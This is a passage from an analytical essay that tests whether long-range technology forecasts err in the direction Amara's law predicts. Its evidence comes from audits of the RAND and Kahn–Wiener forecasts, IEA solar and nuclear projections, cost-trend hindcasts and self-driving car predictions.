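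The calculation can be done for individual forecasts using the database that accompanies Mullins. Records 2429 to 2462 include thirty forecasts from the RAND study, each describing the world of either 1984 or 2000. The table below lists unresolved forecasts at their minimum error, so a lunar base due in 1984 and still absent in 2017 counts as +33 years. It also includes two forecasts that Mullins removed as outliers, one too early and one too late.

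| | Due in 1984 | Due in 2000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 20 years | 36 years | |
| Forecasts | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Fulfilled by the last check | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Mean error, fulfilled only | −6.8 | −10.3 | −7.7 |
| Mean error, all forecasts | at least +12.9 | at least +11.3 | at least +12.2 |

Among the fulfilled forecasts alone, the experts seem to have been too pessimistic, and more so at the longer horizon, as Amara's law would predict. When the unfulfilled forecasts are included, the experts appear too optimistic at both horizons. Of the 30 forecasts, 21 were too early, eight were too late and one was on time.

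An unbiased panel could produce the same false impression. Suppose half of events come 18 years before the forecast date and half come 18 years after it. Events forecast for 1984 then happen in 1966 or 2002, so an auditor checking in 2017 sees both and correctly finds an average error of zero. Events forecast for 2000 happen in 1982 or 2018. The same auditor sees only those of 1982, and finds that every fulfilled forecast gave a date 18 years too late.

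The apparent drift towards pessimism in this example comes entirely from the date of the check. The problem is worst for long forecasts, because they tend to have larger errors and are often for later dates, which leaves less time for a delayed event to appear. Random error can also make the predicted dates in long forecasts too late, through regression to the mean. Both effects should have pushed Mullins's plot towards Amara's pattern, but the plot was still flat. A complete count would probably make the longest forecasts look more optimistic than they do in the plot.

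More time can make the RAND errors larger but can't change their direction. The panel forecast that doctors would be able to correct hereditary defects by 2000, and the gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that regulators approved in 2023 arguably fulfils that forecast. The panel also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The analysts took this to mean machines that start and finish complex tasks unprompted, which today's AI systems arguably do. If so, both forecasts came true more than twenty years late.

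The 30 forecasts aren't independent, though. Nine of the 19 unfulfilled ones concern space travel or rockets, including crewed flights past Mars and Venus, mining on the moon, and passenger transport by ballistic missile. The panel met during the race to the moon, and a single mistake about how long governments would keep paying for it could explain most of the nine. Without them, the average error is still at least +6.3 years, with 12 forecasts too early and eight too late. This is much weaker evidence of optimism, but it still doesn't support the idea that long-range forecasts are too late.

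### When the scoring decides the direction

Several forecasts in the too-late column depend on generous readings. The RAND panel said that "personality-control drugs" would be widely used and accepted by 1984. The analysts dated this to 1961, when France registered lithium as a treatment, three years before the panel made its forecast. But registering a drug doesn't mean it is widely used. The analysts scored a deployment forecast against a capability milestone, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

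The choice of test strongly affected the measured errors of the panel's two forecasts about weather control. The panel forecast that regional weather control would be beyond the experimental stage by 2000. The analysts dated its fulfilment to 1971, when a rain-making programme was operating in Texas, and decided that the programme didn't have to work to count. The panel also forecast that armies would be able to manipulate the weather by 2000. The analysts judged this unfulfilled because there was no conclusive evidence that anybody can manipulate the weather. The errors were therefore −29 years and at least +16 years for much the same technology.

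The panel's forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 is also ambiguous. It could mean vaccines against particular diseases, which existed decades before the forecast. The analysts took it to mean one vaccine against nearly everything, which nobody had made by 2018.

The error recorded for one economic forecast in the same database seems to have the wrong sign. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast that gross world product would rise from $2.1 trillion in 1965 to $10.9 trillion in 2000. The analysts found that it had reached that level by 1980 and recorded an error of −20 years. But that would require growth of almost 12% a year for fifteen years, which the world economy has never come close to. The analysts must have counted inflation as growth. If Kahn and Wiener meant real output, their forecast was too optimistic.

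These examples show that the database's error figures for individual forecasts are unreliable. The analysts rated how much interpretation each forecast needed, and four of the thirty RAND forecasts needed "a lot". Removing those four leaves the average error at about +13 years or more, so the most doubtful cases don't explain the result. Someone who disagreed with many of the analysts' other interpretations could still get a different figure.

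### Audits that ask only whether something exists

Other auditors have checked only whether the predicted technology existed by a set year. They don't need to find the exact date it arrived, but they count forecasts that were too late as correct. If someone forecasts a device for 2000 and it goes on sale in 1970, the forecast passes despite being thirty years too late. This test can reveal optimism, but forecasters who score well may still have been too pessimistic.

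Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to a baffling one. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

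Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, since many of the innovations were radical. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, and the betting odds they gave for those imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred more likely than that. On this reading, they expected at least 90 of the innovations to occur, and about 45 did.

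That is strong evidence of optimism at a 33-year horizon, where the horizon reading predicts pessimism. Someone who is 90% sure something will happen by 2000 presumably expects it some years earlier, so the shortfall understates how early they expected it. Some of the 45 successes may have arrived sooner than Kahn and Wiener expected, but Albright's ratings don't record when they arrived.

Kott and Perconti ran a similar test on forecasts of military technology and got a more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five authors writing in the 1990s, including one whose forecasts appeared in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists and engineers judged how far each forecast had come true. A forecast counted as entirely true if, "in 2020 or earlier", any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, a company offered one for sale, or one was in operational use,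 even experimentally. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

Kott and Perconti's figure is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for horizons over ten years, but the two figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues required the event to fall near the named date, while Kott and Perconti also accepted anything that came earlier. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and set a capability milestone that a single working system could meet. The timing rule alone can change the result. Of the thirty RAND forecasts, four succeed under Mullins's 30% rule, but nine succeed if the event only had to happen by the named year.

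Kott and Perconti also removed the conditions from the original forecasts. If a writer said that a system might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they changed this to say that it would be available by then. This probably made the writers look more optimistic than they were, though their forecasts still scored well. The scores show that long-range forecasts don't always predict technologies far too early, but they don't show whether the systems arrived sooner than expected.

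RAND's look back at its 1964 study has the same limitation. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, lists automated translation among the predictions that came true. The panel had expected it by 1984, but Mullins's analysts dated it to 2009, when Google Translate could handle more than forty languages. Checking only whether the technology existed by 2020 therefore counts a forecast that was 25 years too early as a success. Bauman also includes a forecast that was clearly too late. The panel expected the world's population to be 8 billion in 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020.

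An existence test can detect pessimism if it includes forecasts that something will *not* happen. Kott and Perconti describe a study that included such forecasts. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios about mental health care. They expected nine to occur within thirty years and nine not to, and were right about 13. If any of the second nine did occur in that time, the forecasters were too pessimistic about it.

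Mullins's sample contains no forecasts of this kind, which is a serious gap for a test of Amara's law. People who think a technology will come to nothing seldom give a date. They say it will never work, or don't mention it. An audit of dated predictions will therefore miss some of the most pessimistic opinions, along with inventions that nobody foresaw. The audits can show that people who named distant dates were not generally too late, but they can't rule out that everybody else expected too little.

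The audits agree that forecasters have done better with information technology than with most other subjects. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found the same advantage for systems that gather or process information over those with mainly physical effects. Early and late errors in different fields could therefore cancel out in an average. In the RAND study, global satellite communication arrived 15 years ahead of the forecast and networked library searches 13 years ahead, while the predicted moon base was never built.

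### What the records can teach

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's 2018 audit, found its results hard to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons why old forecasts reveal so little:

- Many are too vague to judge.
- Even for precise ones, the information needed to check them may no longer exist.
- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.
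- There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
- Forecasters had little reason to be accurate, since most expected no one to check.
- Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others.
- Past forecasters worked on different questions, with different training and methods, from people making forecasts today.

Most of these are reasons to doubt the records as evidence of skill, but they matter less for measuring the direction of error. An auditor can see that an event came late without knowing how difficult the forecast was or why one method beat another. The vague wording is a bigger problem, because it can change whether the event counts as early or late. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades,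 depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

The missing confidence levels also make the errors harder to interpret, because a date might be the forecaster's best guess or the year by which the event seemed almost certain. In the second case, the event should usually come before the date, so a negative error wouldn't show pessimism. Mullins treated both kinds of date alike.

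The best-designed forecasting research avoids many of these problems but mostly covers shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts precise political and economic questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When he published the results in 2005, most of the long-range forecasts hadn't come due, and the "long-term" scores were mainly for three to five years. Muehlhauser notes that further evidence on the longer-range forecasts appeared in 2023, but the questions concern elections, growth rates and defence budgets more than the arrival of inventions.

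Holden Karnofsky, then Muehlhauser's colleague at Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He worked with Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three were suitable because they had made many predictions about technology, seemed reasonably thoughtful, and were not famous merely for having been right. The last condition matters because any list of celebrated forecasters will include some who were lucky. Karnofsky concludes that the three were neither great nor terrible, and did about as well as one might expect of a thoughtful person trying something difficult. He thinks forecasts about advanced AI would deserve much more attention even if they were no better than these.

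A right-or-wrong score shows whether the forecasters' record is good enough to act on, but not whether their forecasts were too early or too late. Even the score can be disputed. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post disagreed. The first person went into space in 1961, so the forecast was right if it meant the capability, but much too early if it meant space travel for ordinary passengers.

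The programmer Dan Luu reaches a far harsher conclusion in *Futurist predictions*. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which avoids picking people for their successes or failures, and gave Patrick Dixon a score of 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, and Luu's 7% comes from checking a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for that figure. Because two people can judge the same predictions so differently, the overall percentage depends heavily on who grades them.

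One of the predictions that Luu discusses does err in a clear direction. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was 18 years later than the original date, although only 15 years had passed. The original forecast is now at least 15 years too early.

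## Do cost and adoption forecasts switch from too high to too low as the horizon lengthens?

Energy agencies often publish forecasts for five, ten and twenty years ahead on the same day. These series are the cleanest test of the horizon reading of Amara's law because the forecaster, the technology and the available information are the same at every horizon. Pooled audits can mislead because they mix forecasts by engineers with forecasts by commentators. Quantity forecasts also avoid the problem of unresolved forecasts that distorted Mullins's audits, because anyone can compare a forecast for 2025 with the actual figure, even if the forecast level has still not been reached.

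If Amara's law applies to forecast horizons, each series of forecasts should be too high at short horizons and too low at long ones. The main energy series don't follow this pattern. Forecasts for solar and wind power were too low at both short and long horizons, and forecasts for nuclear power were too high at both. But the forecasts in a series share assumptions, so one wrong growth rate can make them all too high or all too low. A series whose errors never change sign is therefore only one piece of evidence against the law, however many years it covers.

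### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the central scenario of the 2010 edition, world solar capacity grew from 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2008 to 57 GW in 2015, 197 GW in 2025 and 406 GW in 2035. Actual capacity in 2025 was about 2,800 GW, according to Kowatek's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. That is about 14 times the forecast.

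The figures can also be checked as date forecasts, because other sources show when the world reached each level. Energy Matters' *Solar PV To Grow 26-Fold By 2035 (Maybe More)* (2012) gives 67 GW for the end of 2011. pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* cites a finding by the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the IEA, that the 180 GW expected in 2024 was reached in January 2015. Figures from the German broadcaster DW imply about 400 GW at the end of 2017.

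| Level forecast in 2010 | Year named | Year reached | Signed timing error | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 GW | 2015 | 2011 | −4 years | 0.2 |
| 180 GW | 2024 | 2015 | −9 years | 0.4 |
| 406 GW | 2035 | 2018 | −17 years | 0.3 |

The five-year forecast was already far too pessimistic, although Amara's law predicts optimism at that horizon. The result doesn't depend on how capacity is counted, because the agency's forecast of electricity generation was also too low. It expected solar panels to generate 264 terawatt-hours in 2025, and they generated around 2,800, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

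In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the agency kept making this error. Each new outlook started from the latest actual capacity but assumed that the world would keep installing panels at about the current rate. Projected capacity therefore rose in a straight line, while actual capacity grew almost exponentially. The 2010 outlook implied less than 10 GW of new panels a year, DW notes, but the world installed 98.9 GW in 2017.

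The 20-year forecasts were also too low. In 2000 the IEA expected 18 GW of solar capacity by 2020. Energy Bulletin says the world installed that much in 2007 alone, which can't be right because the IEA counted only 15 GW in total in 2008. The world passed 18 GW in about 2009, 11 years earlier than forecast.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made the same mistake. Its *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016) forecast that the United States would have 28 GW of solar capacity in 2020 and 32 GW in 2025. Actual capacity in 2020 was more than twice the forecast. The country then added 43.1 GW in 2025 alone, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The EIA also forecast that the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have 93 GW in 2020 and still have 93 GW in 2030. The European Union added 68.7 GW in 2025.

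Five years later the agency's forecast was still too low. The EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2021* (2021) forecast 658 GW in 2025 for all countries outside the OECD, but China alone added a total of 692 GW in 2024 and 2025. It also forecast no battery storage in those countries in 2025, by which time China had built tens of gigawatts.

Couture and Jacobs (2025), who coordinate a think tank on solar power, conclude that forecasting agencies have repeatedly failed to anticipate its growth. Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine in 2025 that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but its solar projections were far too low. The LUT group's own scenarios were too high. Its paths to a fully renewable energy supply, published in 2017 and 2019, included about 3,500 GW of solar capacity in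 2025, a quarter more than the world had.

### Wind, nuclear and solar thermal power

The IEA's forecasts for solar panels were too low, but its 2010 outlook also covered other technologies, and some of those forecasts were much too high. The table gives capacity in gigawatts. Concentrating solar power, unlike solar panels, uses mirrors to heat a fluid that drives a turbine.

| Technology | 2015 forecast | 2015 actual | 2020 forecast | 2020 actual | 2025 forecast | 2025 actual |
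|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 57 | about 225 | 110 | about 750 | 197 | about 2,800 |
| Wind | 358 | about 430 | 535 | about 740 | 703 | over 1,200 |
| Concentrating solar | 10 | about 5 | 17 | about 6 | 30 | under 10 |
| Nuclear | 431 | about 400 | 502 | about 400 | 555 | about 400 |

Each forecast gets worse as the horizon lengthens, but none changes from too high to too low. The forecasts for nuclear and concentrating solar power were further above the real figures in 2025 than in 2015. If the horizon controlled the direction of error, they should have been too low by 2025. Statistical agencies count capacity in slightly different ways, but the differences are too small to change whether any forecast was too high or too low.

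An unusual event helps explain the error in the nuclear series. A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima power station in March 2011, a few months after the IEA published the outlook, and Japan and Germany then shut many reactors. But nuclear forecasts had been far too high long before that. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected world nuclear capacity in 2000 to be at least ten times the roughly 350 GW it turned out to be. If Amara's law were right, a forecast made about 25 years ahead should have been too low.

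The IEA doesn't present these figures as predictions, and its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) states that none of its scenarios is a forecast. According to Energy Matters, the central scenario describes what would happen if governments kept their recent climate commitments. This defence is fair, since governments did more for solar power after 2010 than they had promised.

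But policy can't explain the whole pattern. The 2010 outlook also had scenarios with no new policies and with strong government action on climate change. All three scenarios were too low for solar panels and wind in 2020, and too high for nuclear and concentrating solar power. The strong-action scenario had 748 GW of solar panels in 2035, a level the world passed by 2021. It had more nuclear capacity than the central scenario, so assuming stronger policies made the nuclear overestimate larger.

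The design of the agency's model may have contributed. In the version that IEA (2002) describes, analysts mainly assumed how much nuclear capacity countries would build, while the growth of renewables depended on their costs. An analyst who trusted official nuclear plans and overestimated the cost of solar panels would make both errors at every horizon.

### Electric cars

Forecasts of electric car sales come closer to Amara's pattern, but the short-term overestimate and the likely long-term underestimate came from different forecasters. Around 2010 Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault and Nissan, predicted that one in ten cars sold in 2020 would run on batteries alone. The actual share was about 3%, and it reached 10% in about 2022. In 2016 the research company BloombergNEF forecast that electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, would make up 35% of sales in 2040. They already made up about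 a quarter in 2025, so they will probably reach 35% many years before 2040.

The ten-year forecast was therefore too high, and the 24-year one looks too low. But Nissan was about to launch an electric car when Ghosn made his prediction, so he had a reason to be optimistic that BloombergNEF lacked. BloombergNEF also made its forecast six years later, after early sales had disappointed, so the two forecasts fit the sequence reading equally well. A series of forecasts from one forecaster would be much better evidence.

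Ghosn's figure for 2020 was about three times too high, but his date was only two years too early, which is a stretch factor of 1.2. When sales grow quickly, a small error in the date produces a large error in the quantity.

### Extending past cost trends

Cost forecasts allow a test with many more technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from the data available in a past year and checking the result against what happened. Their forecasts involve no human judgement. They show whether progress tends to run ahead of its recent trend or fall behind it, and so whether someone who extended the trend would be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

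Farmer and Lafond used a *random walk with drift* in the logarithm of cost:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. A drift of −0.10, for example, means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. To forecast *τ* years ahead, they measured the average change over the previous *m* years, multiplied it by *τ*, and added the result to the current log cost. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to

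τ + τ² ÷ m

The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate because a cost that rises unexpectedly does not tend to return to its old path. The second term arises because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift, and the forecaster repeats that error for every year of the forecast. With *m* = 5, the value used in most of the tests, the typical error is about three times as large at five years as at one year, five times as large at ten, and nine times as large at twenty.

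The model predicts larger errors in long-range forecasts, but neither term makes those forecasts more likely to be too high than too low.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, which gave them 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts, once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. They found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas Amara's law predicts that it would be faster.

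The evidence for long-range optimism is weak because few of the cost records were long enough to test it, but the choice of technologies probably hid some of that optimism. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity and cane sugar. A past forecaster couldn't have known which technologies would stall, and some of the most over-optimistic forecasts would have been for those. However, the basic results stayed the same when Farmer and Lafond removed various parts of their data.

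Their forecast for solar panel prices was too high, though the actual price was within the wide range their model allowed. They had prices up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year. That implies about $0.25 per watt by 2025, in 2013 dollars. Panels actually sold for roughly $0.10 per watt in 2025, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars.

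*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to experience curves, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Using data for 51 products and technologies, it found that experience curves often gave similar results to a simple time trend, because production of many products grows exponentially. But its hindcasts took future production as known. A real forecaster has to predict production too, and the solar forecasts predicted it badly.

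### Experts and models compared

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' existing estimates of future costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from two kinds of model, one that extends the trend over time and one that uses an experience curve. The forecasts started from various past years, and Meng and colleagues checked them all against actual costs in 2019.

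Overall, the models' middle estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the real cost much more often. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect.

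This is mixed evidence for Amara's law. The experts' pessimism fits the law's second half, but the law also predicts too much optimism in the short run, and the comparison shows no sign of that. Forecasts from the models, which have no psychological biases, were also too pessimistic, so at least some of the error came from the technologies speeding up. The six technologies' costs also share influences such as climate policy and Chinese manufacturing, so the fact that all six beat expectations by 2019 doesn't count as six independent tests.

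The pessimism seems to have continued. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper that collects cost data for energy modelers, cites recent studies showing that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Nuclear power is again an exception, as Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

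### Horizon or technology?

These results suggest that the direction of the error depends more on the technology than on the horizon. Someone who knew whether a 2010 forecast for 2025 was about solar panels or nuclear power could have predicted whether it would be too low or too high. From the fifteen-year horizon alone, they could have predicted only that the error was likely to be large.

Long-range pessimism looks more common than it was because people discuss forecasts for technologies that became famous successes and rarely discuss those for technologies that stayed small. Koomey calls the graph of the IEA's solar projections "iconic", and critics have updated it for years. The agency's forecasts for concentrating solar power have no famous graph, although they came from the same table and were more than three times too high by 2025. The agency also expected 2 GW of wave and tidal power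 in 2025, about four times what the world had.

The choice of technologies could also explain why Farmer and Lafond found slight optimism at long horizons when Meng and colleagues found pessimism. Meng and colleagues studied a handful of energy technologies during a period of strong government support. Farmer and Lafond studied more ordinary products, which people are unlikely to cite as proof that we underestimate technology in the long run. About three quarters are metals or chemicals such as benzene, and the rest include milk and Japanese beer.

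Knowing that the direction of forecast errors depends on the technology is useful only if forecasters can tell that direction in advance. One possible predictor is how easily factories can mass-produce the technology. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a 2025 paper, argues that small, modular products such as solar panels can spread faster than large centralised plants because each purchase involves less money and risk. Meng and colleagues' models also predict lower costs in 2030 than the experts do for the more modular technologies, and higher costs for the less modular ones. Solar panels and nuclear reactors fit this explanation well, but analysts proposed it after they knew how both had turned out.

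Some evidence suggests that the idea works as a forecasting method. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a procedure in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site, instead of estimating costs. Analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When its developers tested the procedure on wind turbines, solar panels and concentrating solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. Three technologies are a small sample, and all three were already well known.

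The direction of error may change even for a single technology. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's 2025 outlook projects average additions of 540 to 650 GW of solar capacity a year until 2035. The world added 605 GW in 2025, so the agency is again projecting roughly constant annual additions. The LUT researchers expect additions to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030, which would make the new projection too low, like the earlier ones. But pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency has cut its forecast for renewables by 5%, mainly because it expects less solar power. Installations have to level off eventually, and when they do, a forecaster who still raises every IEA figure because the old ones were too low will be too optimistic.

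## How far off were the forecasts that self-driving cars were close?

Forecasts for self-driving cars were too optimistic by about as much as forecasts for solar panels were too pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2018, executives, analysts and journalists predicted that driverless cars would arrive between 2017 and 2021, but most of what they described hadn't happened by December 2026. The typical wait has been at least twice as long as forecast. The size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depends on what each forecaster meant by a self-driving car.

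### Five milestones

| Milestone | Date reached |
|---|---|
| A ride on public roads with no human driver | October 2015, in Austin |
| A paid service open to the public, with nobody in the driver's seat | October 2020, in Phoenix |
| A service of that kind in ten large cities | February 2026, in the United States |
| A privately owned car that needs no supervision | Not reached |
| A majority of new cars needing no supervision | Not reached |

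Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, reached all three dated milestones. Steve Mahan, who is blind, took the 2015 ride in a small car with a top speed of 25 mph, according to Waymo (2020). Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, described about 100 minivans driving around a Phoenix suburb without a test driver. In the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected customers began riding without safety drivers but had to keep quiet about it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride.

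Waymo reached ten cities on 24 February 2026, when it added four in Texas and Florida, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). That date is generous, because at first only a small number of people could book rides in the new cities, according to Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026). The Texas services also covered zones of only 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Waymo planned to open the services to everyone later that year, so a stricter test would probably move the date by months rather than years.

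Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself unsupervised wherever its owner wants to go. Tesla's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet, which operates only in limited areas. Those cars still wouldn't drive themselves wherever their owners want to go. Tesla may also deliver its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026, but they won't be able to use it, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026).

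### Forecasts of fast arrival

The modern effort to build driverless cars began with races organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The Pentagon wanted a third of its ground forces to be autonomous by 2015 and saw the races as a crucial step (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). In 2004 the best of 15 entries covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. A Stanford team won the next race in 2005, and in 2007 the vehicles had to drive 60 miles in an urban setting while obeying traffic laws. Members of the Stanford team started work at Google in 2009.

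Three years later, at a ceremony where California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a date for public use of the cars (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Fortune (2015) reported a similar remark by Chris Urmson, who ran the project. His goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driving licence, which Californians can get at 16. Most of the other company forecasts in the table below come from Rinehart and a 2021 Gizmodo article.

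Several forecasts use the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineers' association. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human driver in a set area or under set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

In the table, a forecast that names only a year is due at the end of that year. If the month when a forecast was made is uncertain, its wait starts in the middle of the year it was made. For unresolved forecasts, the table shows the minimum error as of December 2026, marked "≥". Text in quotation marks is the original wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

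| Made | Forecast | Milestone meant | Due | Error (years) | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Pentagon: a third of ground forces autonomous | Military vehicles in use | 2015 | ≥ +11 | ≥ 1.9 |
| Sept 2012 | Brin, Google: years "on one hand" until people can "experience this" | Public service | Sept 2017 | +3 | 1.6 |
| About 2014 | Expert survey: automated freeway driving widespread | Private cars, freeways only | 2020 | ≥ +6 | ≥ 1.9 |
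| About 2014 | Expert survey: full automation in some vehicles, such as taxis | Public service | 2030 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Oct 2015 | Urmson, Google: on sale in about four years | Private car | Oct 2019 | ≥ +7 | ≥ 2.8 |
| 2015 | *The Guardian*: you will be a "permanent backseat driver" | Private car | 2020 | ≥ +6 | ≥ 2.1 |
| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu: driverless cars for Chinese consumers | Private car | 2020 | ≥ +6 | ≥ 2.1 |
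| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla: "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Private car | Dec 2017 | ≥ +9 | ≥ 5.5 |
| 2016 | Ford: mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals | Cars in mass production | 2021 | ≥ +5 | ≥ 1.9 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: "the majority" of rides autonomous "within five years" | Most rides on one platform | 2021 | ≥ +5 | ≥ 2.1 |
| 2016 | Business Insider: cars that handle every road situation "debut in 2019" | Private car | 2019 | ≥ +7 | ≥ 3.0 |
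| 2017 | McKinsey: Level 4 vehicles "will probably appear" in five years | Public service | 2022 | −2 | 0.7 |
| 2017 | Honda: a Level 3 car on the market | Level 3 car on sale | 2020 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Jan 2018 | General Motors: mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals | Cars in mass production | 2019 | ≥ +7 | ≥ 4.5 |
| May 2018 | Waymo: purchase of "up to 62,000" minivans | Fleet size | None | – | – |

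Of the 14 forecasts with a date, 12 were too early and two were too late. Ten of the 12 are still unresolved. The median stretch factor is at least 2, and it can only rise while those ten remain unresolved. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, arguably fulfils the Ford and General Motors forecasts, although a different company made it. Counting it would hardly change the errors for those forecasts, but they would become final figures instead of minimums.

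Some of these statements were weaker than forecasts. The Pentagon had set a target, and Urmson was partly describing a hope. Waymo's purchase has no score because the company had only an option to buy "up to" 62,000 minivans, and the announcement cited in the table set no deadline. The option still shows how many cars Waymo thought it might need. A second deal for up to 20,000 Jaguars brought the possible total to 82,000, but Waymo's fleet was about 2,000 in August 2025. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls believing since 2017 that large-scale commercial use was close and being excited by the minivan announcement.

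Analysts also overestimated the effects. In 2016 the World Economic Forum expected driverless vehicles to produce $67 billion in economic value and $3.1 trillion in benefits to society by 2021, according to Rinehart. At the end of 2021 Waymo's driverless service was still open to the public only around Phoenix.

The forecasts with the shortest horizons have the largest stretch factors in the table, mostly because of how the factor is calculated, so the pattern gives less support to the horizon reading of Amara's law than it appears to. The unresolved forecasts from 2014 to 2018 were all made roughly 8 to 12 years ago. After ten years, a two-year forecast has a factor of 5 and a five-year forecast has a factor of 2, even if both forecasters were wrong about the same event for the same reason.

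The expert survey is better evidence because the same people gave short and long forecasts. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* combined the survey with a roadmap for transport. According to University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead*, the survey covered 20 leading experts, with a follow-up survey of more than 200 people at a symposium. According to an article in the trade magazine WardsAuto, the forecast was that automated driving would be widespread on freeways by 2020, start to enter cities by 2025, and be complete in some vehicles, such as taxis, by 2030.

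The six-year forecast was too early, the eleven-year one was about right and the sixteen-year one was ten years too late, which is the order the horizon reading predicts. But the forecasts also had different milestones. "Widespread" freeway driving requires millions of cars, while taxis in one suburb are enough for "some vehicles". The experts may have been too optimistic about deployment and too pessimistic about capability, whatever the horizon. They also expected automation to begin on freeways before city streets, but Waymo started with taxis in towns.

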